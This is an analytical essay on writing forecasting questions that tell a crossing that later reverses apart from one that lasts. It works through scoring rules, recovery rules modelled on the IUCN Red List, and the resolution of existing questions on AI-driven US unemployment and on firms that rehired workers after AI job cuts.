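Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, make the general case for quick feedback. Their research programme on "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, competed in tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. The organisers chose questions that would resolve soon under strict criteria. On more than 400 questions over four years, the programme's average error scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its rivals, which included a prediction market of analysts with access to classified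 information. This shows that short-range questions are good for finding and training skilled forecasters, but not that those forecasters would be equally good at judging whether a lost job market will recover. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that little is known about how well these forecasters predict rare, extreme events.

Forecasters don't always earn a large score when a question resolves early. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the forecasting site averages each person's score over the question's whole planned life, counting the time after an early resolution as zero. Someone who averaged +50 for two years before a crossing resolved a ten-year question would finish with +10. Touch questions can resolve yes at any time but no only at the end. Without this rule, people could game them by forecasting a high chance of yes at the start and lowering it later. Even if their score is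 small, forecasters find out early whether they were right.

A crossing is also easier to judge than a recovery. One published figure above 10% establishes a crossing, while a recovery needs a return rule, and people can misread or dispute every part of that rule. A harder question may also attract fewer forecasters, though Rethink Priorities' *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?* found little reason to trust a forecast from 30 people much more than one from 10.

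A more serious objection is that adding an outcome can change people's estimate of the crossing itself. Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets* describes an experiment on forecasts of how many games the Miami Heat, a basketball team, would win. One group estimated the chance of 4–7 wins and the chance of 8–11, while another estimated the chance of 4–11. The first group's two estimates should have added up to roughly the second group's figure, but their total was higher. The researchers saw a similar effect in real markets, including a series of 153 run by Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs.

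One explanation is that people start by giving each outcome an equal chance and then adjust too little. With two outcomes, the starting chance of crossing is 50%. Splitting "crossed" into two outcomes raises it to 67%. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated some of the classic experiments on this bias with 603 Americans and mostly confirmed the results, though with weaker effects. So a forecaster who would have given crossing a 40% chance might give the two crossed outcomes a total of 45% without learning anything new.

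### The case for a third outcome

Two forecasters can give the same answer to a touch question, say a 40% probability of crossing, and still disagree widely about what follows. One may expect a bad year or two for call-centre workers, while the other expects the jobs to disappear and the workers to stay unemployed. A government that believed the first forecaster would extend unemployment benefit for a while. If it believed the second, it might pay for retraining or early retirement.

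Good Judgment's *One Question Two Tariffs* describes a forecasting question that combined two events with different probabilities. Before the US Supreme Court ruled on two sets of tariffs, the betting site Polymarket asked about both in one question. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked about them separately, and its forecasters consistently thought the court was more likely to strike down the "reciprocal" tariffs than those related to trafficking. The estimates converged after the judges heard oral arguments, so splitting the question was most informative early on. Separating recovery from crossing is a different kind of split, because recovery comes after the crossing and depends on it, but forecasters' estimates of it could differ just as much.

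A third outcome would also have helped in the argument about the Paris goal. If the two sides had to label a path that peaks at 1.7°C and returns to 1.5°C in 2090 as either "missed" or "met", they would disagree even after seeing every temperature reading. If they could also choose "crossed and recovered", they could agree on what had happened and argue separately about whether it was good enough.

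### The case for asking for numbers instead

Even three outcomes don't record how far or for how long a threshold was crossed. Unemployment among call-centre workers would count as "crossed and recovered" whether it reached 10.2% for two months or 30% for four years before recovering fully.

Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, argues that a yes-or-no forecast is a poor guide to harm when the harm depends on the size of the event. He compares it to health insurance that pays a fixed sum to anyone who is "very ill", whatever the illness. He doesn't treat questions with three possible values separately because they behave like combinations of yes-or-no questions, so his criticism also applies to forecasts with three outcomes.

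Let K be a threshold and p the probability of exceeding it. If harm is proportional to the size of the event, a careless estimate of the expected harm above the threshold is K times p, which assumes that every event that crosses the threshold stops exactly at K. The correct estimate replaces K with the average size of the events that exceed it. At high thresholds, the two estimates become almost equal for thin-tailed quantities such as human height, where extreme values are very rare, but not for fat-tailed quantities, where a few events are enormous. If the chance of exceeding a size is inversely proportional to that size raised to the power α, the correct estimate is α/(α − 1) times the careless one. This ratio is 2 when α = 2, and almost 8 when α = 1.15, a value Taleb uses in an illustration.

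This is less of a problem for an unemployment rate than for war deaths, because the rate can't exceed 100%, but a level of 10% still leaves a lot of room above it. In a reply to a later paper by Taleb and others, Tetlock and colleagues agree that forecasts of extreme risks need continuous probability distributions instead of single probabilities. They think the two kinds of question suit different purposes.

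For the call-centre example, each forecaster would give separate distributions for the peak, the number of months above 10%, and the rate on the end date. Some evidence suggests that forecasters can do this for AI. Metaculus analysed its own AI questions and reported that forecasters did better on continuous questions than on yes-or-no ones. The comparison isn't very firm, because the two types covered different subjects and were scored differently.

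Forecasting three distributions also takes more work than forecasting one probability, and nobody can be sure of the peak or the total time above the level until the period ends. The distributions require a quantity that someone measures regularly on the same scale. If the best evidence is a yes-or-no fact, such as whether a regulator can order a system's shutdown, there may be no peak to forecast.

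### Defining the three outcomes

For an indicator X, the author of a three-outcome question needs a level L, an end date T for crossings, and a return rule. The rule consists of a return level R, which is L or lower, a minimum time that X must stay at or below R, and a deadline n years after the first crossing. The outcomes are then:

- **Not crossed:** X is never above L up to and including T.
- **Crossed and recovered:** X first goes above L on or before T, and then stays at or below R for the minimum time, completing it by the deadline.
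- **Crossed and not recovered:** X first goes above L on or before T, and does not complete the minimum time at or below R by the deadline.

Exactly one of these outcomes must occur, because X either goes above L by T or doesn't, and if it does, it either satisfies the return rule in time or fails to. When the danger is an indicator falling too low, as with human oversight, the author swaps "above" and "below" and sets R at L or higher.

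Because the two crossed outcomes can't both happen, the chance of a crossing is the sum of their probabilities:

P(crossed) = P(crossed and recovered) + P(crossed and not recovered)

Anyone who wants only the answer to the touch question can therefore get it by adding two numbers.

For example, an index might have a limit of 10 and yearly readings of 8, 9, 11, 12, 10 and 9, with a return rule that requires two consecutive readings at or below 10 within five years of the crossing. The index crosses the limit in the third year and completes its return in the sixth, so the question resolves as crossed and recovered. If the return level were 9 instead, only the last reading would qualify, and forecasters would have to wait at least another year.

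Two yes-or-no questions are enough for the simplest return rule, which counts X as recovered if it is at or below L on date T. Any path that ends above L must have crossed it, so the chance that X crosses L and recovers is the chance that it exceeds L at any point by T minus the chance that it is above L on T. If a forecaster puts these at 40% and 10%, the chance of crossing and recovering is 30%. This subtraction no longer works if the rule includes a minimum time or a deadline that depends on the date of crossing.

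### How the third outcome changes the scores

Forecaster A gives a probability of 0.60 that the limit is not crossed, 0.30 that it is crossed and the crossing is later reversed, and 0.10 that it is crossed and the crossing is not reversed. Forecaster B gives 0.60, 0.05 and 0.35 for the same three outcomes. Both put the chance of crossing at 0.40, but A thinks a crossing would probably be reversed, while B thinks it would probably last.

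A common way to score such forecasts is to square the error, so lower scores are better. On the two-outcome question, the error is the difference between the forecast of 0.40 and the result, which is 1 if X crosses and 0 if it doesn't. If X crosses, both forecasters score (1 − 0.40)² = 0.36.

With three outcomes, the scorer squares the error for each outcome and adds the results. If X crosses and recovers, A scores 0.60² + (1 − 0.30)² + 0.10² = 0.86, and B scores 0.60² + (1 − 0.05)² + 0.35² = 1.385. B does much worse because B gave recovery only a 5% chance, compared with A's 30%.

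| Result | Two outcomes, A and B | Three outcomes, A | Three outcomes, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not crossed | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.285 |
| Crossed and recovered | 0.36 | 0.86 | 1.385 |
| Crossed and not recovered | 0.36 | 1.26 | 0.785 |

A's scores of 0.36 and 0.86 are on different scales, so the increase doesn't mean that A became a worse forecaster. It is more useful to compare A with B on the same question. The 0.86 is a sum of errors, a method that comes from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau and added up the errors for every possible class of weather. His score runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in something that doesn't happen. Many people now use a shorter version for yes-or-no questions, which counts only one of the two errors and runs from 0 to 1. On Brier's original scale, the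 two-outcome score after a crossing would be 0.72 for both forecasters.

Brier designed his score so that forecasters do best on average by stating their true beliefs, and this still holds with three outcomes. If A's probabilities are correct, A can expect an average score of 0.54, and someone who copied B's forecast could expect a worse score of 0.665. But B will still score better on this question if X crosses L and stays above it, so it takes many questions to show which of them is better at predicting recoveries.

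The Brier scores for "not crossed" are slightly odd, because A and B gave this outcome the same probability, yet A scores 0.26 and B scores 0.285. B does worse because it put most of the remaining 0.40 on one wrong outcome, although the result is no evidence of who was right about recovery. The logarithmic score, which Metaculus uses as the basis for its scores, avoids this because it depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome. A and B therefore get the same score when X doesn't cross. When X crosses and recovers, A scores −1.20 and B scores −3.00, where higher is better.

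A question's author also has to decide whether some wrong forecasts are closer to the truth than others. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, from the documentation for the scoringrules software package, notes that Brier's method treats each category separately, and that one could argue for counting the distance between categories when they have a natural order. If "crossed and recovered" lies between the other two outcomes, B's forecast was one step away from the truth. The ranked probability score, a standard method for ordered categories, gives A 0.37 and B 0.4825 after a recovery, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.525 to about 0.11. But the order isn't always obvious. Four years at 30% unemployment followed by a recovery could do more harm than a permanent rise to 10.5%. Unless the author is sure of the order, a score that ignores it is safer.

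### Deciding when a return counts

A three-outcome question with a careless return rule can be worse than one with only two outcomes. A common fault is using the same deadline for the crossing and the recovery. If both must happen by the end of 2030 and X crosses in November 2030, it has one month to recover. The question would almost certainly resolve as crossed and not recovered, even if X came back in January 2031. If X had crossed in 2027, it would have had three years to recover. The outcome would then depend partly on when X crossed, which has nothing to do with how reversible the change was.

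Starting the recovery period at the crossing solves this. With a three-year period, a crossing in November 2030 has until November 2033 to reverse. However, the question may then stay open for up to three years after T. An author who can't wait that long could accept crossings only until 2027 and still finish in 2030. The IPCC's scenario categories have a milder form of the same problem, because their deadline is fixed at 2100 and the "Neg" pathway narrowly misses it.

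When the recovery period is counted from the crossing, an early tally can overstate the recovery rate, because recoveries can resolve as soon as they happen while failures to recover resolve only at the deadline. Suppose X crosses its level in ten countries on the same day, four recover within two years, and the other six are still above the level at the three-year deadline. A tally at the end of the second year would include only the four recoveries and show a rate of 100%, although the true rate is 40%. The tally should include only crossings whose full recovery period is over.

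Flicker is a different problem. If the level is 10% and the monthly figures are 10.1%, 9.9%, 10.2% and 9.8%, X has crossed twice and returned twice while barely changing. Requiring X to stay at or below 10% for a minimum time, such as six consecutive months, would fix this. So would a lower return level, such as 9%, which small wobbles around 10% could not reach. Similarly, a thermostat may switch a heater on at 19°C and off only at 21°C so that it doesn't keep switching back and forth. The author can also apply a minimum time to the crossing, as the IPCC in effect does by averaging temperatures over 20 years or more.

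A minimum time won't prevent every relapse. Mongabay's *Study highlights dangers of declaring conservation success too soon* (2025) describes the woylie, a small Australian marsupial that conservationists moved from endangered to a lower-risk category in 1996. Soon afterwards its population fell by 90%, and by 2008 it was critically endangered. After more conservation work, it improved to near threatened in 2024. A forecasting question that counted the 1996 change as a recovery would have resolved as crossed and recovered just before the collapse.

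The question's author could require X to stay below the level until the deadline. That would catch more relapses, but no question could resolve early as a recovery, and a relapse one month after the deadline would still be missed. It is more practical to set a reasonable minimum time below the level, make the resolution final, and open a new question if X crosses the level again. The woylie's collapse suggested that conservation efforts had ended too soon, which is also a reason not to relax efforts after a question resolves as a recovery.

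Revised data can make a crossing or a recovery disappear. A statistics office might publish a figure of 10.1% and correct it to 9.8% three months later, after a touch question has already resolved yes. The question writer should state which version counts. Using the first published figure gives a quick and final answer but preserves mistakes, while using the figures as they stand a year later corrects more of them but delays the answer by a year. The question also needs a rule for changes of method, because a new survey could push X below the level even if employment hasn't changed.

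### The Red List's five-year rule

Conservationists have used a written return rule for years. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) keeps the Red List, which sorts species by extinction risk. According to *Three decades of classifying threatened species* (Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues, 2026), assessors had applied its criteria to 172,620 species by 2025. The categories and criteria have not changed since 2001, though IUCN has updated the accompanying guidelines 16 times to clear up ambiguities and adopt new methods.

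Under those guidelines (IUCN, 2024), assessors may move a species to a lower threat category only if it has met none of the higher category's criteria for at least five years, but they should move a species to a higher category without delay. A species can therefore enter a worse category more easily than it can leave it. COSEWIC's *Table 6. Guidelines on transferring between status categories during a reassessment* shows that Canada's official species assessors follow the same five-year rule.

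The five years start when, according to the data, the species stopped meeting the criteria. Suppose an endangered bird has had a large enough population since 2019, but nobody reassesses it until 2024. It can move to a lower category at once because the five years have already passed. If assessors can't tell when the improvement happened, they count from the year of the current assessment. A forecasting question could likewise count from the month a figure describes instead of the date an agency publishes it.

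IUCN also separates real change from better information. In one of its examples, a species with an estimated 150 individuals is endangered, and a new estimate of 400 moves it down to vulnerable. If the known population grew from 150 to 350 and surveyors found another 50 animals elsewhere, assessors record a genuine change, because the growth alone crossed the threshold of 250. If the known population grew only to 200 and surveyors found another 200 elsewhere, they record the change as new information.

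A question about unemployment could use the same test. Suppose the rate falls from 11% to 9%, but 1.5 percentage points of the fall come from a new survey method. Without the new method, the rate would be 10.5%, still above the 10% threshold, so the fall would not count as a recovery. The test works only if the statistics office publishes enough detail to separate the effect of the new method from the real change in unemployment. IUCN corrects classification errors in the Red List without delay, which it can do because the list is a running record. But a forecasting question has to end, and forecasters would object if someone reversed its resolution years later.

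A forecasting question needs a deadline, and the Red List rule has none. A species can qualify for a lower category after forty years, and nobody has to rule before then that it failed to recover. The deadline must also leave enough time for X to fall. If X must stay below the level for five years and the deadline is five years after the crossing, X would have to fall back on the day it crossed. An eight-year deadline would give it three years to fall, but a question about crossings up to 2030 could then stay open until 2038. Because AI changes so fast, requiring one year below the level with a three-year deadline may be a better compromise, even though it would miss some relapses.

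Species recoveries are rare. Fuller Lab's *A good problem to have*, about a study by Mu-Ming Lin, reports that only 15% of genuine category changes between 2007 and 2024 were to a lower threat category. About one in a thousand assessed species has made such a move because its population really improved. The five-year wait delays some of these moves, but it can't explain most of the imbalance. We can't infer from these figures how often job markets or human oversight would recover, because animal and plant populations decline for different reasons. But a written return rule can exist for decades and still produce few recoveries, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that "crossed and recovered" is likely just because it is a listed outcome.

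IUCN acknowledges that the boundaries between its categories are partly subjective, because assessors are dividing a continuous risk into blocks. A 10% threshold for unemployment is also partly subjective, since 9.9% is almost as bad as 10.1%, but it can be useful if people choose it in advance and keep to it.

### Using a pair of questions

An author can also split the problem into two yes-or-no questions: "Will X go above L by T?" and "If so, will it recover within n years?" Forecaster A would answer 40% and 75%, and Forecaster B would answer 40% and 12.5%. Multiplying each forecaster's two answers gives the probability of crossed and recovered, which is 30% for A and 5% for B.

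The pair of questions and the three-outcome question carry the same information if they use the same level, end date and return rule, and if each forecaster answers both parts of the pair at the same time. The only exception is a forecaster who gives crossing no chance, because the second answer then has no meaning. The logarithmic score also gives the same total for both formats. After a recovery, A scores −0.92 for the crossing and −0.29 for the recovery, which add up to about −1.20, A's score on the three-outcome question. Squared errors don't add up in this way, though A still scores better than B.

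Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* describes a similar format. In its example, forecasters gave Alphabet, Google's parent company, a 56% chance of declining in market value if the search engine Bing reached a 5% market share, and a 44% chance if it didn't. Metaculus scores only the forecast whose condition comes true. For a recovery question, only the "if yes" forecast makes sense, because recovery is possible only after the indicator has crossed the level.

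Many forecasts about recovery therefore never receive a score. If each of 20 questions has a 40% chance of a crossing, forecasters can expect only about eight to test their views on recovery. A three-outcome question doesn't really avoid this loss. When X stays below the level, the logarithmic score is the same for A and B, and the small difference in their Brier scores isn't evidence about recovery.

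Asking two questions has its own drawbacks. Someone has to write and maintain both, and different people may answer each. If the typical answer is 40% to the first and 75% to the second, the product may not match what any one forecaster believes. A reader who sees only the second question could also mistake "75% chance of recovery" for a prediction that the crossing will happen.

In return, the first question resolves as soon as X crosses, so the pair keeps the quick feedback of a two-outcome question. Forecasters tend to give the crossing a higher probability when it is split into two outcomes, and asking about it as a single yes-or-no question should reduce that tendency. After a crossing, forecasters can keep updating their answers to the second question as they learn how high X has climbed. These are good reasons to prefer the pair when its author can attract enough forecasters to both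 questions.

Metaculus also allows a yes-or-no question to lead to a continuous one. The continuous question could be how many months X will take to satisfy the return rule, with an upper limit of 36. Metaculus scores a result beyond the limit as a yes-or-no event, so the probability a forecaster puts above 36 months is the chance that X doesn't recover in time if it crosses. Forecaster A would put 25% there, and multiplying this by A's 40% chance of a crossing gives the 10% for crossed and not recovered. The continuous question would also distinguish a recovery in six months from one in thirty, which the three-outcome question would treat as the same. The height of the peak would still need a separate question.

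## Job displacement that reverses

Several websites host forecasting questions on US employment and unemployment, and some name AI as the cause. If AI pushed many people out of work and most later found jobs, these questions would resolve differently from one another, some as if nothing had happened.

### One month is enough

The simplest touch question is Kalshi's *LU3*, a set of contract terms for the US unemployment rate. Kalshi, an exchange where people trade on future events for real money, chooses a set of months and a level. The contract pays $1 if the seasonally adjusted rate for any of those months is above the level. A rate of exactly 10.0% does not count as "above 10%".

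The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the unemployment rate at 8:30 a.m. If the new figure is above the contract's level, trading in the contract stops at 10:00, and Kalshi normally settles it by the next day. Revisions after that don't count. Unemployment could stay high for one month or ten years without changing anyone's payout, so traders have no reason to think about which is more likely.

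Kalshi can list the contract at many levels, in steps of 0.1 percentage points, and together the prices show how high traders expect the rate to go. Suppose "above 6%" trades at 40 cents, "above 8%" at 15 cents and "above 10%" at 5 cents. Read as probabilities, these prices imply a 25% chance that the peak falls between 6% and 8%, and a 10% chance that it falls between 8% and 10%. Kalshi also has a market for 2026 that settles at the year's highest monthly rate, according to ClearMarket's *Unemployment rate maximum, before January 2027* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of prediction markets. These markets show how far the rate might rise above a threshold, which partly addresses Taleb's complaint that a single threshold hides the size of an event, but they don't show how long the rate would stay there.

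The LU3 terms also allow contracts on the rate falling below a level. A contract on "below 5%" for 2027 to 2029 would pay out at once if the rate were 4.4% in January 2027, before any rise. To test for recovery, Kalshi would have to list the contract after a crossing and for later months only. Even then, a single month below 5% would trigger the payout.

Kalshi's single-month contracts are end-date questions. Those in Kalshi's *Unemployment in January 2026?* (2026) traded from 9 January to 11 February. The rate was 4.3%, so the contract for "above 4.2%" paid out and the one for "above 4.3%" did not. A series of these contracts would track a recovery month by month, but traders priced this one only about a month ahead, which is too late to forecast whether a rise in unemployment will last.

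A single-month contract for a distant date would be more useful. Kalshi could list "above 10% in December 2029" beside "above 10% in any month to December 2029", and the difference between the two prices would give the chance that the rate rises above 10% and falls back by that date.

### Deciding whether AI was the cause

Kalshi pays out regardless of what caused the unemployment. Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, has a question that does depend on the cause, *Will AI cause the US Unemployment Rate to exceed 10% before 2030?* Its author promises to resolve it yes only if AI is directly responsible for at least three percentage points of the rate. If the rate were 11% and AI accounted for two of those points, the answer would be no, even though the rate would have been only 9% without AI.

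The author will judge this by "sober economic analysis" and wait at least six months after a spike for better data, but the spike doesn't have to last that long. If unemployment reached 11% in March 2028 and fell to 6% by September, the author would use the later data to decide what had happened in March, and the question could still resolve yes.

A quick recovery might affect the ruling anyway. The author also counts a spike with some other cause if "the jobs don't come back because AI takes them over", which treats a failure to recover as evidence that AI was responsible. By the same reasoning, the author might rule that AI had not caused a rise that reversed within a year, because it would look like an ordinary recession. The question could therefore miss temporary displacement in particular.

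The clause does not settle another case. Suppose a pandemic pushes the unemployment rate to 12%, the rate later falls to 8%, and AI accounts for 3.5 points of that 8%. AI has kept people out of work on a large scale, but the rate was above 10% only while the pandemic was the cause.

Another Manifold question requires a rise of at least 3% in unemployment and a credible poll in which most economists, or the largest group of them, call AI a major contributor. The poll makes the result depend less on one person's opinion, but "3%" is ambiguous. It could mean three percentage points, which would take unemployment from 4% to 7%, or a 3% relative increase, which would take it from 4% to only 4.12%.

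Economists might not agree within six months either. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, reviews the early evidence. One study found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had dropped by 13% relative to other workers. Researchers in Denmark found a similar decline among young workers but no strong link to whether their employers had adopted generative AI.

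The attribution rule probably has a large effect on the odds. Manifold's users gave its question a 19% chance in April 2025 and 18% that December. *Will the US unemployment rate reach 10% before 2031?* (txmerritt, 2023), a Metaculus question, has no condition about AI, and forecasters gave it a 55% chance in November 2025. That question runs a year longer and has different forecasters, so the rule can't explain the whole gap. These forecasts are also about a year old, which is a long time in AI.

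Another Metaculus question, *Will the unemployment rate for recent college graduates in the United States* (2025), asks whether that rate will spend three months at 20% or higher by the end of 2029. A single month at that level would not count, but this is still a touch question, because a recovery after the three months can't change the result. Forecasters put the chance at 34% in November 2025.

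### Forecasts for set years

Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* avoids thresholds. Its forecasters estimate quantities such as employment, pay and working hours in particular years, and they give a full probability distribution for each. On 5 December 2026, Metaculus showed these forecasts for the change in total US employment since 2025:

| Year | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
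|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | −2.3% | 0% | +1.8% |
| 2030 | −6.2% | −0.9% | +3.2% |
| 2035 | −11.3% | −2.2% | +4.5% |

Forecasters answered a separate question for each year, so a line drawn through the medians doesn't establish that they expect a slow decline. Someone who expects employment to fall 10% by 2032 and mostly recover by 2035 could enter the same three forecasts as someone who expects a gradual decline.

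Forecasters on the hub estimate total employment, whatever moves it, so the questions don't mention AI as a cause. Metaculus still gives reasons to think that AI accounts for most of the expected change. The BLS projects employment growth of about 3% over the decade. Forecasters who assume that AI stops improving on benchmarks expect employment to be 0.7% higher in 2035, about three points above the main forecast. That difference is only a rough estimate of the effect of further AI progress, because 61 people answered the main question and 48 answered the other. Metaculus plans to repeat the comparison with a single group.

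Combining the hub's forecasts with the older touch question gives a rough estimate of the chance of a temporary spike in unemployment. The hub's lower quartile for employment change in 2030 is −6.2%, so forecasters see about a 25% chance of a fall at least that large. If the labour force stayed the same size and unemployment started at 4.3%, that fall would put unemployment at about 10.2%. The touch question gives a 55% chance that unemployment reaches 10% before 2031. Subtracting the 25% leaves a 30% chance that it crosses 10% but is back below it in 2030. I wouldn't trust this number, because the forecasts are a year apart and come from different people, and workers who leave the labour force lower employment without raising unemployment. But forecasters are already close to having what they need to estimate this chance.

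One of the hub's questions is about the long-term unemployment rate, which covers people who have been looking for work for many months. The median forecast is 2.8% in 2030 and 3.9% in 2035. A rise in this rate would suggest that people who lose jobs are struggling to find new ones, even if total employment looked fairly stable.

Karger and colleagues also asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public about two specific years, 2030 and 2050. In a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, experts expect the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attribute about half of the decline to AI, which amounts to roughly 10 million lost jobs. Participation could fall steadily to 55%, or it could drop to 50% in 2038 and then recover to 55%. The 2050 forecast would be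 equally right in both cases, but in the second a government would have had to deal with a much smaller labour force in 2038.

Even so, the study has some bearing on whether displacement reverses. Karger and colleagues note that in standard economic models, the effect of rapid technological change on employment is uncertain in the short run and neutral in the long run. The models allow employment to fall and predict that it will eventually recover, but they don't specify when. Experts who forecast that millions of jobs would still be missing in 2050 under the rapid scenario seem to think recovery would take more than twenty years, if it came at all. Given the AI progress they actually expect, the typical respondent in every group predicts only a small fall in labour force participation, in line with an ageing population.

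### How the 2020 spike would have resolved

The COVID-19 pandemic and the closures that came with it caused a sharp rise in US unemployment that later reversed. The rate reached about 14.8% in April 2020, was below 10% by August, and was below 4% by the end of 2021. AI did not cause this rise, but the figures are a good test of how forecasting questions resolve.

| Question about the 10% level | Result | Month that settles it |
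|---|---|---|
| Touch: is the rate above 10% in any month of 2020 or 2021? | Yes | April 2020 |
| End date: is the rate above 10% in December 2021? | No | December 2021 |
| Three outcomes: after a crossing, does the rate stay at or below 10% for six months in a row, within three years? | Crossed and recovered | January 2021 |

Under terms like LU3's, trading would have ended on the May morning when the BLS published April's figure, just when people most needed forecasts of how long the unemployment would last. The end-date question would have stayed open until the end of the following year, but its answer would have been the same even if the pandemic had never happened.

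A yearly average is another way to record a spike in unemployment. A commenter on *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$*, a forum post about a bet on 2027 unemployment, was offered a second bet on whether the mean monthly rate in 2029 would be higher than 8%. The mean for 2020 was about 8.1%, so the same bet on 2020 would have narrowly resolved yes, although the rate was well under 8% by December. Like the degree-years that climate researchers use, a yearly mean doesn't distinguish a short, high spike from a longer, lower one. Four months at 14% and eight at 5% average 8%, the same as a full year at 8%.

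The speed of the 2020 recovery is a poor guide to how quickly jobs lost to AI would return. Many of the people who lost jobs that spring were on temporary layoff, and their employers called them back when businesses reopened. An employer that has replaced its call centre staff with software has no planned reopening at which to call them back.

### When the rate recovers and the workers do not

The unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work, so it can fall when people stop looking. A commenter on Manifold's *Will AI take 50% of human jobs before 2045?* gives an example in which AI takes 60% of all jobs and half of the people who lost them stop looking. The commenter puts the unemployment rate at 30%, but of every 100 workers, 40 still have jobs and 30 are looking, so the rate is 30 out of 70, or 43%. That is still below the 60% who lost their jobs. If the 30 still looking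 also gave up, the rate would fall to zero, and a three-outcome question based on it would resolve as crossed and recovered even though nobody had found a new job.

In Metaculus's account of the first round of forecasts, Ľuboš Saloky, one of the professional forecasters on the Metaculus hub, predicts that employment will be about 11% lower by 2035, allowing for discouraged workers who leave the labour force. The crowd's forecast at the time was a fall of about 3%. Employment as a share of all working-age adults would be a better basis for a recovery question than the unemployment rate, which can improve when people stop looking for work.

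But even that share can recover through different people. In *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied what happened when AT&T replaced telephone operators with mechanical switching. Operating a switchboard was then one of the most common jobs for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940 the company automated more than half of the US telephone network, city by city, so the economists could compare cities that had already switched with cities that hadn't.

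Most of the operators' jobs disappeared. Young women who came of age afterwards were no less likely to work, because secretarial jobs and lower-paid work such as waitressing grew enough to make up the difference. But ten years later, the former operators were more likely than similar women in other cities to be in lower-paying occupations or out of work. A question about young women's employment would have resolved as recovered, or never crossed its level, and would not have measured the harm to the women whom the machines replaced.

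Studies of mass layoffs find similar lasting harm even when automation isn't the cause. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan used administrative records from Pennsylvania to follow long-serving workers who lost jobs at struggling firms. They estimated that these workers' long-term losses averaged 25% of earnings a year. The losses were large even for workers who found new jobs at similar firms.

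Steven Davis and Till von Wachter studied men who lost steady jobs in mass layoffs in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011). Those laid off when national unemployment was below 6% lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings over the rest of their careers, while those laid off when it was above 8% lost 2.8 years' worth. So the height of a peak in unemployment affects workers long after the rate has come back down. Someone laid off at the peak may never recover as much of their earnings as someone laid off two years earlier would have.

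Policy can reduce these losses. Karger and colleagues cite research finding that a US programme for workers displaced by foreign trade shortened their unemployment by more than a quarter of a year on average and raised their total earnings by over $18,000. For a worker who had earned $50,000 a year, that gain would replace only about a quarter of a loss equal to 1.4 years' earnings.

An occupation can also shrink while national unemployment falls. Patrick Molgaard, another of the hub's professional forecasters, gives the example of photographic process workers, whose numbers halved between 2010 and 2015 after digital cameras had made most of their work obsolete. Over the same five years, the US unemployment rate fell by almost half as the country recovered from the financial crisis. Molgaard uses the example to make a different point, that displacement can be slow.

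### Firms that cut staff for AI and hired again

Some AI job cuts have already reversed, at least in part. The best-known case is Klarna, a Swedish payments company that claimed its chatbot did the work of 700 customer service agents and went a year without hiring anyone. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that focusing too much on cost had led to "lower quality", and he began recruiting human agents again.

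The reversal was small. Klarna had shrunk by more than a thousand employees, and at the time of the report it had two new agents, both freelancers. A spokesperson said that, apart from these agents, the company would still not replace staff who left. A question about whether Klarna would hire human agents again would have resolved yes even though its workforce was still far below its earlier size.

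In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs as it introduced an AI "voice bot". Weeks later it told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that it had not considered "all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. The bank apologised, and the union said the workers could keep their jobs, move within the bank or take redundancy. The union also said that calls had been increasing and that managers had offered overtime and asked team leaders to answer phones.

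This is close to a full recovery, but it covers only 45 people in a contact-centre workforce of about 2,400. It also happened so quickly that monthly unemployment figures would barely have shown it. Earlier that year, the same bank was reportedly hiring more than 100 software engineers in India after dismissing hundreds of workers in Australia. Rehiring in another country restores the employer's headcount but not the original worker's position.

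Ford, the newest large case, is less clear than its coverage suggests. In June 2026 the company admitted that automated quality systems had not worked as well as it had hoped. SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026) reports that over three years Ford had "hired, promoted or brought back" about 350 veteran engineers, many of them former employees. But the engineers who were promoted had not lost their jobs, and none of the published figures show how many of the 350 had left because of AI. The case is good evidence that a company can overestimate AI, but weaker evidence that displaced workers get their jobs back.

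### How often employers reverse their cuts

In an October 2026 article carried by the news outlet KSL, the Associated Press reported that it was unclear how common such reversals are. Several organisations have tried to measure them but count different things.

In February 2026, the workforce firm Careerminds surveyed 600 human resources professionals who had laid people off in the previous year, according to HCAMag's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts*. For *Navigating the AI era*, the recruitment company Robert Half asked US managers whether they had restored positions. SHL, which sells tests for job applicants, surveyed 2,036 employed adults in the United States and Britain, and SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) describes the results. The workplace data company Visier analyzed records of 2.4 million employees at 142 companies, according to Axios' *"Boomerang"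 hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025).

| Source | Who or what it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Careerminds, in HCAMag | Employers that made AI-led layoffs | 32.7% had refilled 25–50% of the roles; 35.6% had refilled more than half |
| Robert Half | Employers that cut positions after adopting AI | 3 in 10 had added them back |
| SHL, in SmarterArticles | Employed adults who say that AI replaced them and the same employer asked them back | 19% in the US, 13% in Britain |
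| Visier, in Axios | People laid off for any reason | About 5.3% returned to the same employer |

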